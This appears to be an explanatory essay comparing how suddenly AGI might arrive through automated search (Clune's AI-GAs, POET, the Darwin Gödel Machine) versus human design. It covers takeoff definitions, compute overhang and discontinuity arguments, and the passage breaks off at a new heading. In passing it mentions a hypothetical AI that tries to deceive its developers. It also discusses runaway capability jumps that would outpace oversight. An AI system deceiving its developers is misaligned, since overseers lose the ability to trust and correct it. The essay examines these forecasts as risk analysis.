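# Fast or medium takeoff: could human-designed AI jump in capability as suddenly as AI found by automated search?

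## What are the two routes to AGI, and what counts as a fast or a medium takeoff?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, unlike a chess or translation program, which handles one task. The transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level is called takeoff. Researchers disagree about when AGI might arrive and whether takeoff would take decades, which would give governments and companies time to respond, or only days.

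How people build AGI may affect how suddenly it arrives. Clune (2019) described two routes in *AI-GAs*. On the first, researchers design the parts of an intelligent machine and combine them by hand. On the second, an algorithm searches for such a machine by itself. Clune thought it far more conceivable that AGI would arrive suddenly and unexpectedly by the second route.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what the system does. A network's architecture is the layout of its parts and the connections between them. The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the weights in response to examples or rewards. The training environment supplies those examples and rewards, and may be a set of labelled photographs, a simulated obstacle course or a library of text. Training compute is the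 total amount of calculation used to develop the system. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

### Design by hand and search by algorithm

Clune calls the first route the manual path, and it has two phases. In the first, researchers look for the building blocks that intelligence might need. Examples include convolution, which scans a whole image for the same pattern, and attention mechanisms, which let a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. Clune lists nearly sixty candidates and calls the list very partial. He says most machine learning papers introduce or refine a single block.

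In the second phase, someone has to combine the blocks into one working machine. Researchers rarely mention this task, which Clune thinks is extraordinarily difficult. The blocks can be combined in a great many ways, and a block that works well with some blocks may fail with others. Anyone debugging the machine would face dozens or hundreds of interacting parts, many of them opaque. The notable attempts Clune could cite in 2019 combined about six to thirteen blocks. He also saw a social obstacle, because scientific credit goes mostly to small teams that publish a few papers a year, while this phase might occupy one very large team for years or decades, like the Apollo programme.

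On the second route, researchers would leave most of this work to an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA. Clune argues for this route partly from the history of computer vision. Engineers first tried to program vision by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures and had a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the entire process, and performance improved. Clune expects learning to replace hand design in building machine learning systems too. His other precedent is Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent process that produced the human mind, although it required an enormous amount of computation.

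An AI-GA consists of two nested loops. The outer loop searches over learners by generating candidates, varying them and keeping the ones that do well. In the inner loop, each candidate learns its tasks, and its results steer the next round of the search. For animals, evolution is the outer loop and learning within a lifetime is the inner one. The outer loop can be slow and wasteful as long as it produces learners that learn quickly. It doesn't have to imitate evolution, because several other optimisation methods also work, which is partly why Clune objects to the label "evolutionary approach".

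He divides what the search must find into three "pillars". The first is the architecture. In 2019, an architecture found by automated search held the best result on ImageNet, a heavily contested benchmark for image recognition. The second pillar is the learning algorithm. In one line of work, the outer loop searches for initial weights that let a network learn a new task quickly with an ordinary learning rule. In another, it trains a network that can then learn through its internal activity while its weights stay fixed.

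The third pillar is the training environment, which Clune considers the hardest and least understood. He and his colleagues took an early step with a program called POET, which starts with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. Once the robot can handle the course, POET copies it with small changes, such as a wider gap or a taller stump, and tests its current robots on the copy. It discards courses that are too hard or too easy to teach the robots anything, and transfers the best robot to each course it keeps. The old robots continue training on the old courses, and a robot from one course sometimes solves another on which progress had stalled. But POET could vary only the features of obstacle courses. It could not invent a game of chess or a math problem, and a full AI-GA would need a generator without that kind of limit.

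Researchers would still make some design choices for an AI-GA, such as what kinds of artificial neuron its networks consist of. Clune hypothesizes that an AI-GA needs fewer building blocks than the manual path does. He thought it was more likely to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He expected the manual path to produce more capable and useful systems in the near to middle term. He also mentions a "mimic" path, in which neuroscientists would copy animal brains as faithfully as they can, but he doubts that it is the quickest.

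### Where language models fall

Clune predicted that people would pursue hybrids of the two routes and that it would often be difficult to tell which route a given project was on. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now the most important case, and they are hard to classify.

People designed the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and Clune names transformers among the building blocks of the manual path. People also choose the learning algorithm, select the training text and plan the later stages of training. But the model learned to translate and explain jokes during training, without anyone writing a module for either, and its developers find out how good it is at these tasks by testing it.

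If the criterion is who controls the three pillars, language models belong on the manual side, since people still make the main decisions about architecture, learning algorithm and environment. In 2019, Clune grouped training a computer to generate text with training it to recognise images or play Go, and contrasted all of these with an AI-GA. But language models do not fit his picture of the manual path very well. He pictured a project on the scale of the Apollo programme that would combine hundreds of separate modules, whereas much of the models' capability came from training a fairly uniform network on a great deal of text with a great deal of compute. Clune had allowed for something like this. He wrote that a few building blocks might be enough, but that a system that learned everything from a few basic principles would seem to him more like an AI-GA than like manual engineering.

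Language models therefore fall between the two routes, closer to the manual one. Calling them "human-designed AI" is slightly misleading, because people design the training process and only indirectly shape the model it produces. Their position could also shift if AI systems start doing the research on architectures and training methods, because the human-led route would then have something like an outer loop.

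### Clocks, economies and years of progress

The most familiar scale for takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate (or medium) one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scale doesn't clearly cover takeoffs that last weeks, but a bigger problem is that the start and end points of a takeoff are vague. "Human level" is hard to define for systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Bostrom also used "superintelligence" both for a mind that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field and, in a stronger sense, for one that vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellect, and AI could reach these two levels years apart.

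In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slow takeoff was the more likely kind. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected that before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. Even this slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than today's. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while at 3 per cent, close to the recent average, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily count as medium under Bostrom's definition.

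A third yardstick is progress in physical technology. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, uses as her baseline the average pace of progress over roughly the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace each later calendar year will bring.

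Cotra sorts views on takeoff into three camps. On the fast view, AI that improves AI leads to vastly superhuman systems within months. Physical technology changes little at first, but the new systems then produce in months, weeks or even days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the same feedback exists but depends on automated factories and the rest of AI's physical supply chain, so it builds more gradually and its effects are visible earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics of catastrophic risk expect no takeoff at all. On this view, AI speeds up research somewhat or merely keeps it from slowing down.

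These measures can diverge widely. Suppose that in January 2030 a company completes a system that equals human experts in every intellectual field. It sets the system to work on AI research inside its own data centres and sells no access. By September its successors are far beyond any human. Meanwhile, world output still grows by 3 per cent a year, and batteries and materials improve at their usual pace. The company spends 2031 on preparations and starts selling access in January 2032. During 2032 world output doubles, and physical technology makes forty years of progress.

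By Bostrom's definition this is a medium takeoff, because it lasted eight months. By Christiano's definition it is not a slow takeoff, because output rose by only about 13 per cent in the four years before 2032. Cotra's measure is years of progress per calendar year. It is exactly one for 2030, the year in which AI rapidly passed the human level, and rises to forty in 2032, still well short of centuries of progress in a few weeks.

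Now suppose that weaker AI systems had been on sale all along, and that the world economy had grown by 10, 15, 25 and 40 per cent in the four years up to 2032. Output would then have more than doubled before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition, even though the eight months in the laboratory would be the same as before.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out the same weakness, that Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions can give different results when capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. They therefore separate takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which existing capabilities change the economy. Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND report, and the human researchers directed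 and checked it.

The two can diverge even without secrecy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves steadily but remains a negligible part of total output until shortly before it dominates. Such a takeoff is slow in terms of technology but fast in terms of GDP. Whether this happens depends on how quickly AI output grows, as a reader showed in a reply to the piece. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Over four years, AI output grows from about 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent. If human output is 1, the total rises from 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. In the next year, AI output reaches 300 per cent of human output and the total rises from 2 to 4, its first doubling within one year.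 The takeoff is therefore barely slow by Christiano's test.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the economy has grown by little more than an eighth in the preceding four years. In this simple model, the economic definition therefore depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of about three each year. That is useful to know, but most people who ask whether AI could suddenly run out of control have something rather different in mind. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* goes further and calls economic growth an overrated measure of takeoff.

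### Speed, jumps, concentration and feedback

These measures all concern speed, whereas a jump, or discontinuity, is a gain far above the earlier trend on the same measure. A natural unit for its size is years of progress at the old rate. If the best score on a benchmark has risen by two points a year for a decade, and a new system then adds twenty points at once, the jump equals ten years of progress. The size depends on the measure and the trend fitted to it, so the same system may be a large jump on one benchmark and none on another.

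A takeoff can be fast without any jump. For example, a measure of capability might double in 1,024 days, then in 512, then in 256, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Suppose AI reaches the human level after eight doublings, the last of which takes eight days. The next four doublings take four days, two days, one day and twelve hours, so capability grows sixteenfold in seven and a half days. If that is enough for superintelligence, the takeoff is fast even on Bostrom's scale. A forecaster who had spotted the pattern in the first few doublings could have predicted the takeoff almost to the day.

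Less extreme takeoffs are easier to believe. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares Tom Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep but continuous. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and up to another year to reach significantly superhuman systems. That is a medium takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

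Conversely, a very large jump in capability can come with a slow takeoff. A single discovery might take AI overnight from well below human level to human level, the equivalent of ten or twenty years of progress. If progress then returned to its old pace, superintelligence would still be decades away.

A fast takeoff does not have to involve concentration or feedback, though people often assume both. Concentration means that the takeoff leaves a single company, state or AI system with far more powerful AI than anyone else has. A fast takeoff might not do this, since several laboratories with similar methods could go through the same stages within weeks of each other. A slow one might, if a state that controlled the supply of chips built up an overwhelming lead over thirty years. Feedback means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A takeoff could be fast without feedback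 if a better algorithm appeared when enough hardware to exploit it was already in place. Feedback also doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, because progress can gradually stop if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

Some AI safety researchers would rather drop the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff, which they find too unclear to reason with. They consider thresholds such as Christiano's four years and one year arbitrary, and see no reason to treat a world that just meets the definition differently from one that just misses it. They also object that the terms imply other beliefs, for example that a slow takeoff means an alert public or an easier technical problem. They would instead name milestones, such as the automation of coding, then of all AI research, then of nearly the whole economy, and estimate the time between them.

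This is a fair objection to much loose writing, but the terms are still useful. Researchers have disagreed for about a decade over whether progress is smooth or sharp, and a list of dates does not explain why anyone expects one or the other. It seems better to keep the terms and name the measure each time: elapsed hours or months, growth in output, years of technical progress per calendar year, or benchmark scores compared with the earlier trend. Where "fast takeoff" or "medium takeoff" appears without a measure, it refers to Bostrom's scale.

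Clune's comparison needs the same care. A system that reaches general intelligence without warning is primarily a jump in capability, and that jump happens before the point from which Bostrom measures takeoff. If an automated search produced a human-level system tomorrow, we still wouldn't know how long the takeoff would last. That would depend on how much further the same search could go, and how soon.

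## Why might automated search reach general intelligence suddenly?

Clune argues in the safety discussion of his 2019 paper that a search could reach general intelligence suddenly. An AI-GA, he writes, is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that leads to intelligence superior to our own. He notes that many AI researchers expect progress to be slow and predictable, but a search might break that pattern if somebody finally combined the right building blocks with enough compute. The same amount of compute might have done little of interest without those building blocks, so earlier experiments would have given no warning. The experimenter might learn only afterwards that the building blocks were the right ones. Clune compares this to the science fiction story in which a scientist starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes up to find that it has created sentient life.

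He does consider such an event unlikely any time soon, and he expects signs of much progress beforehand. But he also thinks a large step change is possible at a time when nobody believes an AI-GA is in sight. These views are compatible only if signs of progress are a poor guide to how much remains, so that researchers might watch their searches improve for years and still badly misjudge how close they were.

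By contrast, Clune claims that no amount of compute spent on training a computer to recognise images, play Go or generate text will suddenly make it sentient. "Sentient" usually means able to feel, but takeoff concerns what a system can do. Clune discusses artificial feelings separately and says that the problem they raise is not unique to AI-GAs, so "sentient" here probably means generally intelligent.

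On that reading, his discussion of training environments supplies a reason for the claim. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. It can become superb at Go, but no amount of Go will teach it to write poetry or do science, because the game never requires either. The same is true of learning to sort photographs. The reasoning is much less convincing for text, since a large library contains poems, proofs, software and philosophical arguments, and training a system to predict all of it rewards some competence in each. This doesn't settle whether language models gain abilities abruptly, but they don't face the limit that a Go program does.

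### Where the warning signs might fail

Clune's discussion of how to run the search explains why there might be so little warning better than his safety section does. To reward candidates for intelligence, researchers would first have to define and measure it, which scientists and philosophers have failed to do for centuries. Even with a good measure, most candidates would score zero. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who study open-ended search and imagine breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. The test would give the search no signal until the descendants were about as clever as a human child. A chart of the best score would stay flat for almost the whole of evolution and then shoot up, even though the organisms had been changing all along.

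A search can also get stuck if it accepts only immediate improvements in its score. Clune imagines engineers a few hundred years ago who look for clean energy by selecting technologies with slightly lower emissions. They would never have arrived at nuclear power, which grew out of basic physics.

For these reasons Clune prefers an open-ended search, which keeps producing new challenges and solutions without aiming at a final target. He expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to one or more of those challenges. Nobody would need to define general intelligence, because we would know it when we saw it. This is convenient for the people running the search, but if no measure tracks the distance to general intelligence, they can't forecast its arrival in the obvious way, by extrapolating a trend.

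Thresholds could make the jump even more surprising. In a toy model of the search, each challenge that an agent solves leads, on average, to k new challenges that agents can also solve. If k is below 1, the process dies out after an expected total of 1/(1 − k) challenges, which is 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. If k is above 1, the process can keep growing until it runs out of hardware. A modest improvement to one ingredient might move k from 0.99 to 1.01, and a search that had always died out could then keep going on the same machines.

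In this model, however, forecasters would get more warning than it first seems. Runs last longer as k approaches 1, which anyone comparing them would notice. Growth is also slow just above that threshold. At k = 1.01, the expected number of new challenges per generation takes about 694 generations to rise a thousandfold, which is 29 days if a generation takes an hour and 13 years if it takes a week. A sudden arrival therefore requires either very short generations or a single improvement that raises k well above 1.

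### A stream of better learners

In issue 63 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Yuxi Liu and Rohin Shah summarized Clune's paper. In their version of the scenario, which relies more on luck, a giant computation makes one good random choice and suddenly outputs a very powerful learning algorithm that needs few examples. One commenter on the newsletter disagreed, expecting the computation to keep producing better learning algorithms while people found better ways of adapting them to real tasks. At some point, one of the resulting systems would try and fail to deceive its developers, who would then fix the problem, give up the approach or restrict themselves to less capable systems.

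The reply fits how an outer loop works, since a general learner would normally develop from learners that were almost as good. If those earlier learners were useful, somebody would probably have tried to use them.

But the ancestors give a warning only if people test them on something relevant. An agent in a simulated world might get better at exploring, planning and learning from others for a long time while still scoring zero on ordinary benchmarks. Capability could also grow rapidly without a jump. If a search doubled some measure of capability every hour, that measure would grow 256-fold while the scientist slept for eight hours, and the result would be as surprising as a jump. The commenter could therefore be right that there would be no jump but wrong about how much time people would have to respond.

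Another disagreement in the same issue was about how hard it would be to build the worlds in which the agents would learn. Shah thought that the complexity of the real world had been crucial to human evolution, that simulating enough of it would be very difficult, and that existing multi-agent game worlds were nowhere near complex enough. A reader replied that about 25 developers working for ten years could have built the game Minecraft, and that one person had written its core in two years of spare time. The reader thought a small team with a budget of 10 to 100 million dollars could build a world that was complex enough. If Shah is right, building such a world would take a large engineering project, which would be hard to overlook. A sudden arrival is easier to imagine if a single team could do it fairly quickly, as the reader thought.

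### How POET improved

POET, the program that invents obstacle courses for simulated robots, is a small working example of the kind of search Clune has in mind. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), the robot is a two-legged walker. A small neural network controls the motors in its hips and knees, using 24 numbers that describe its body and the terrain ahead. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

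A walker must score 200 on its course before POET makes altered copies of that course, up to 512 at a time. POET keeps only copies on which a walker scores between 50 and 300, and gives priority to the most novel. When it runs out of room, it retires its oldest courses.

To train a walker, POET creates 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network, scores them, and shifts the weights towards the versions that did well. A walker from another course replaces the current one if it does better, either immediately or after one step of training.

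The researchers then took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers on them directly with the same optimiser. They made five attempts per course, each of up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the 230 points that count as success. The new walkers had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, which avoided the penalty for falling.

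*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) made a fairer comparison, using a later version of the algorithm. It picked an early, a middle and a late course from each of five runs and gave direct training the same compute that POET had spent on each. Direct training coped with the early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. A second, widely used learning algorithm did no better. A hand-made curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to full height in fifty small steps also failed on the harder courses. These experiments are good evidence for one of Clune's premises, since the same compute achieved far more in POET's search than in direct training.

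They don't show that the change comes as a surprise. The progress of a whole run is more informative about that. The original POET described each course with a few hand-picked numbers, which limited the courses it could generate. In the enhanced version, a second neural network draws the terrain, and this network can itself grow more complex. The enhanced version also has a more general test of novelty, based on whether a course changes the ranking of the walkers. A walker that holds one leg in the air may come last on flat ground and first among high stumps, so the stumps count as a new kind of challenge. A third change made it harder for visiting walkers to displace residents by luck.

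Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers produced so far in the run, and that POET later solved. The two versions had similar counts at first. After about 20,000 rounds, the original's count levelled off because it was running out of new courses. The enhanced version's count kept rising almost in a straight line until the experiment ended at 60,000 rounds, slowing slightly after 30,000 because harder courses needed more training before they could produce offspring.

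For roughly the first third of the experiment, an observer could not have told from the curves alone which version would stall. This supports Clune's worry that the importance of an ingredient may become clear only late. But the version with the right ingredients improved steadily for longer, with nothing like an explosion in its curve. Abrupt gains do occur on individual courses, for example when a walker with a better gait arrives from another course and replaces one that has been stuck for a long time, but these gains average out over dozens of courses.

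POET is still a weak test of general intelligence. The curve counts new challenges, which is little evidence of how capable any one walker is, and the walkers tend to specialise. Wang and colleagues expect even the enhanced version to flatten eventually, because there is only so much to discover in a world of obstacle courses. The experiment also used little compute. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or 216,000 core-hours. At a generous 100 billion operations per second for each core, the total is less than 10²⁰ operations, about a ten-millionth of a training run of 10²⁷.

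### Searches for algorithms and software

More recent searches have produced things people can use outside a simulator. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh and colleagues (2025) applied automated search to a central task in AI, designing the rule by which agents learn from rewards. Their team at Google DeepMind trained many agents on different games while an outer loop adjusted the rule the agents used to update themselves. The rule found using 57 Atari games outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games not used in the search. A rule found using a larger and more varied set of environments performed even better.

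AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind also introduced in 2025, searches for computer programs. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the most promising versions become starting points for the next round. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. On a set of more than fifty mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. These results are impressive because mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for decades, but most of the improvements are small.

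The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to develop, uses automated search to improve the system that does the searching. It starts with a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading, writing and running software) that rewrites its own code. An archive keeps earlier versions as possible starting points, much as POET keeps its old courses. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On a second programming benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains were large but accumulated over many changes, such as better tools for editing files. The language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout, which limited how far the process could go.

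The record so far therefore supports the commenter, since these searches improved round by round and their developers could follow the progress. Yet in each case people had chosen a score in advance, and the search could earn partial credit from the start. Clune's argument is strongest where no score has been chosen in advance and early attempts earn no partial credit. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine also rely on language models to suggest changes, so they get much of their ability from the human-led route. Both produce code that people can read, so a crucial improvement is less likely to go unrecognised.

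### What human evolution proves

Clune cites biological evolution mainly as proof that automated search can work, but others see it as a precedent for a sudden jump. Animals with nervous systems had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years when, within a few million years, one line of apes developed larger brains and language. Its descendants now dominate the planet. The genetic changes were small compared with the change in what the animals could do. If natural selection could produce such a large difference that quickly, an artificial search might too.

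Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes this reading in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal passes on its genes but little of what it learns. Early humans became much better at teaching one another, so knowledge began to accumulate across generations. Pope attributes humanity's sudden rise to the removal of this bottleneck. AI developers already store what their systems learn and build on it, so they no longer have the same bottleneck to remove.

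Whether the reply works against an AI-GA depends on how the AI-GA is designed. POET avoids the bottleneck because each new course starts with a copy of a trained walker, including everything the walker has learned. Other searches have the bottleneck, such as those that produce networks whose weights stay fixed while they learn, because whatever such a network learns about a particular task is lost at the end of its life. If these agents began to leave records for their successors, they might repeat the human transition. Clune hopes for something similar. He suggests placing whole populations in the generated worlds, where language and culture could emerge and each agent could draw on the group's growing knowledge.

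Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, objects to an earlier step in the analogy. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues against the idea that an outer algorithm will be the "lead designer" of AGI, meaning that it determines what the inner algorithm fundamentally is and how it operates, while humans look at the result and have no idea what it is doing. A search that only adjusts a few understandable settings in human-written code does not qualify, and neither does architecture search. By this standard, the image recognition record that encouraged Clune in 2019 is not a precedent, nor is POET, which invents the courses but leaves the learning algorithm as people wrote it. DeepMind's search for learning rules comes closer, although people still designed the framework for the search.

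Byrnes, who stresses that he is no expert on the subject, doubts that an outer loop could supply enough information to specify such an inscrutable algorithm. As a rough illustration, choosing the best of 512 candidates provides at most nine bits of information, because 512 is 2⁹. If the design of a general learner took a million bits, the search would need at least 111,000 rounds of selection. With all 512 candidates running in parallel, that would take about 77 days if each candidate needed a minute of testing, and about 300 years if each needed a day. One would expect a search for general intelligence to produce learners that take a long time to evaluate.

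The calculation applies to searches that learn only which candidate did best. Clune points out that an outer loop can also use gradients, which indicate how to change each of a network's weights and can carry far more information per trial. Language models can also help by suggesting sensible changes instead of random ones. Byrnes's objection is therefore strong against a blind imitation of evolution but weaker against the searches that people now run. But the more guidance people and language models provide, the less the process resembles Clune's scenario, in which a few simple ingredients produce a mind that nobody designed.

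### The price of repeating evolution

In 2020 Cotra estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴¹ operations, counting the activity of nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Spread over a billion years, this is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second. The figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, which an AI-GA would also need. But evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and a search that was might need much less computation.

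A very large training run of 10²⁷ operations falls short of this estimate by a factor of 10¹⁴, so nobody is going to recreate evolution by accident on today's computers. Compute would have to double more than 46 times to close the gap. That would take about 23 years even if the largest runs grew fourfold every year, and it is hard to see who could pay for such growth or supply the electricity.

Clune predicts that researchers will find out what made evolution productive and reproduce it in a simpler form, which would take many orders of magnitude less compute than evolution did. He acknowledges that enough compute may still not be available before the manual path succeeds. He would have been much more confident that an AI-GA would succeed first if vastly more compute had become available overnight.

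The size of the gap makes an early arrival unlikely, but it also means that better ideas have to close most of it, and ideas may not arrive at a steady rate. Suppose one discovery cut the computation the search needs by a factor of 100,000. Hardware spending that grew fourfold a year would take more than eight years to deliver the same benefit. The discovery would cause a jump in capability only if the search was already within a factor of 100,000 of having enough computation to succeed.

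A search that needed a lot of computation would also leave a lot of hardware available once it succeeded. Discussing Clune's paper on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett argued that this path was almost guaranteed to produce a compute overhang, which is hardware already in place that a better algorithm could use immediately. Training populations of agents in rich environments takes far more computation than running one finished agent, so the machines used to find the first general intelligence could immediately run many copies of it. For example, a search that used 10³⁰ operations in a year would need hardware capable of about 3 × 10²² operations per second. If one agent needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same hardware could run about 30 million of them.

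Another reader, Gurkenglas, objected that the first successful agents might be so weak that even all this hardware would only make them commercially competitive. Barnett agreed that his argument did not guarantee a sudden jump in the profitability of any single system, but maintained that the machines would hold a great deal of economic power by then. Language models have this overhang too, since training one takes far more compute than answering a question with it. But an automated search also uses compute on all the learners it tries and discards, so its overhang could be much larger. Even if the agents were mediocre, thirty million of them could do a considerable amount of work, and the laboratory could assign some of them to improve the search.

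## Could one missing idea make a human-designed system jump?

Researchers designing AI by hand, like those using automated search, could find a better algorithm after a lot of hardware has already been built. They might lack one idea and build larger and larger data centres while they look for it. The argument that finding it would cause a jump has three premises: general intelligence needs a part that nobody has yet, the other parts achieve little without it, and the hardware in place when somebody finds it will be enough to scale it up immediately. If all three are true, people could design every component of an AGI and still be surprised by its arrival.

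Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of AI, has long believed in such a threshold. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage from that year in which Yudkowsky took the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans as a slight hint that general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place.

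In September 2021 he went through Christiano's essay on takeoff line by line and then argued about it with Christiano. In one illustration, which contains all three premises, he supposed that chimpanzees already have perception, a stock of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and that adding some capacity for reflection produces a human. An engineer who had built such a mind could make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, and could run some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster.

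Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 19 of the 20 crucial insights would have 95 per cent of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not just fly a little more slowly than their successful aeroplane. No currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet.

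### A rival to language models

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) adapts the argument to a world that already has language models. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise from unimpressive to superhuman.) Byrnes doubts that an outer loop will design AGI and expects people to work out the crucial algorithm themselves. He thinks that language models, whatever developers add to them, will never found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. They get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which he thinks brings a lot of ability quickly but offers no clear way to go far beyond what people already know.

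Byrnes therefore expects a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, to replace them. His evidence that it exists is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as more or less one uniform learning algorithm. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The brain's design is simple enough to fit in the genome, and the same design that served people on the savannah later enabled farming, computers and spacecraft. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, at least one very powerful learning algorithm is left to discover.

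Byrnes guesses that training such a system to human level would take less than a thousandth of the compute that went into the language models of 2022. He thinks going from the first results that look at all like AGI to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the figure in the millions. Byrnes expects this step to take at most two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that goes all the way. Two years would be a medium takeoff on Bostrom's scale, and the single training run could be a fast one. None of this requires AI that improves itself. He thinks the new algorithm is probably 5 to 25 years away, but he holds this estimate loosely.

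Byrnes attributes the lack of warning partly to how good language models already are. A new approach will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do something they can't, which gets harder as they improve. He thinks the new approach will be almost finished by the time it reaches that point. This supports the second premise without appealing to chimpanzees, because an early version could work reasonably well and still look useless next to the products already on sale.

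### Parts that need one another

A threshold could plausibly occur in Clune's second phase, in which somebody combines the building blocks into one machine. Sixty candidate blocks form 1,770 pairs that might interfere with each other, and there are more than 10¹⁸ ways to choose which blocks to include. A team might have every necessary block except one, or have them all but fit two of them together incorrectly. In either case the machine might hardly work, and the team would not be able to tell from its failures how close it was to working. A project on the scale of Apollo would be hard to hide, but the machine's abilities could still jump when the team fixed the last fault.

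How much one missing part matters depends on whether the parts are complements or substitutes. In economics, complements are worth little without each other, like a lock and its key, while substitutes can replace each other, like coal and gas in a power station. Suppose founding a company takes ten abilities, and an AI fails if any one of them fails. If it is 95 per cent reliable at nine and 1 per cent reliable at the tenth, it succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time. Raising the tenth to 95 per cent makes its success rate 95 times higher, about 60 per cent. If the abilities were substitutes and only their average mattered, the same change would raise that average from 86 to 95 per cent, which might look like an ordinary year's progress.

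But complements don't produce a jump by themselves. If the tenth ability improves from 1 to 2 to 4 per cent over several years, overall success visibly doubles each time. Developers also have a strong reason to work on the tenth ability, because improving the other nine further would barely help.

Meanwhile, people can also supply the missing ability. Byrnes himself describes current AI as needing people to step in repeatedly, assign tasks and keep the larger project on track. A company can sell such an AI long before the AI can work without people. Replacing the people might still produce a considerable jump. If the AI does its share of a project in one day and the people need nine days for theirs, removing them makes the project ten times faster. Christiano expects a smaller effect because he thinks people will be adding only modestly to a process's output by the time they drop out of it.

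Researchers can test how much a system depends on one part by removing it and measuring how much worse the system performs, an experiment called an ablation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran small ablations on key innovations from 2012 to 2023. An earlier estimate had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency over that period. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold. A laboratory that had missed one of the tested ideas could therefore have made up for it with a fairly modest amount of extra compute, so none of them was a missing piece that would have made a system jump. Ablations can only test ideas that somebody has already found, so these results don't rule out a jump from an undiscovered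 one.

### Would somebody have found it already?

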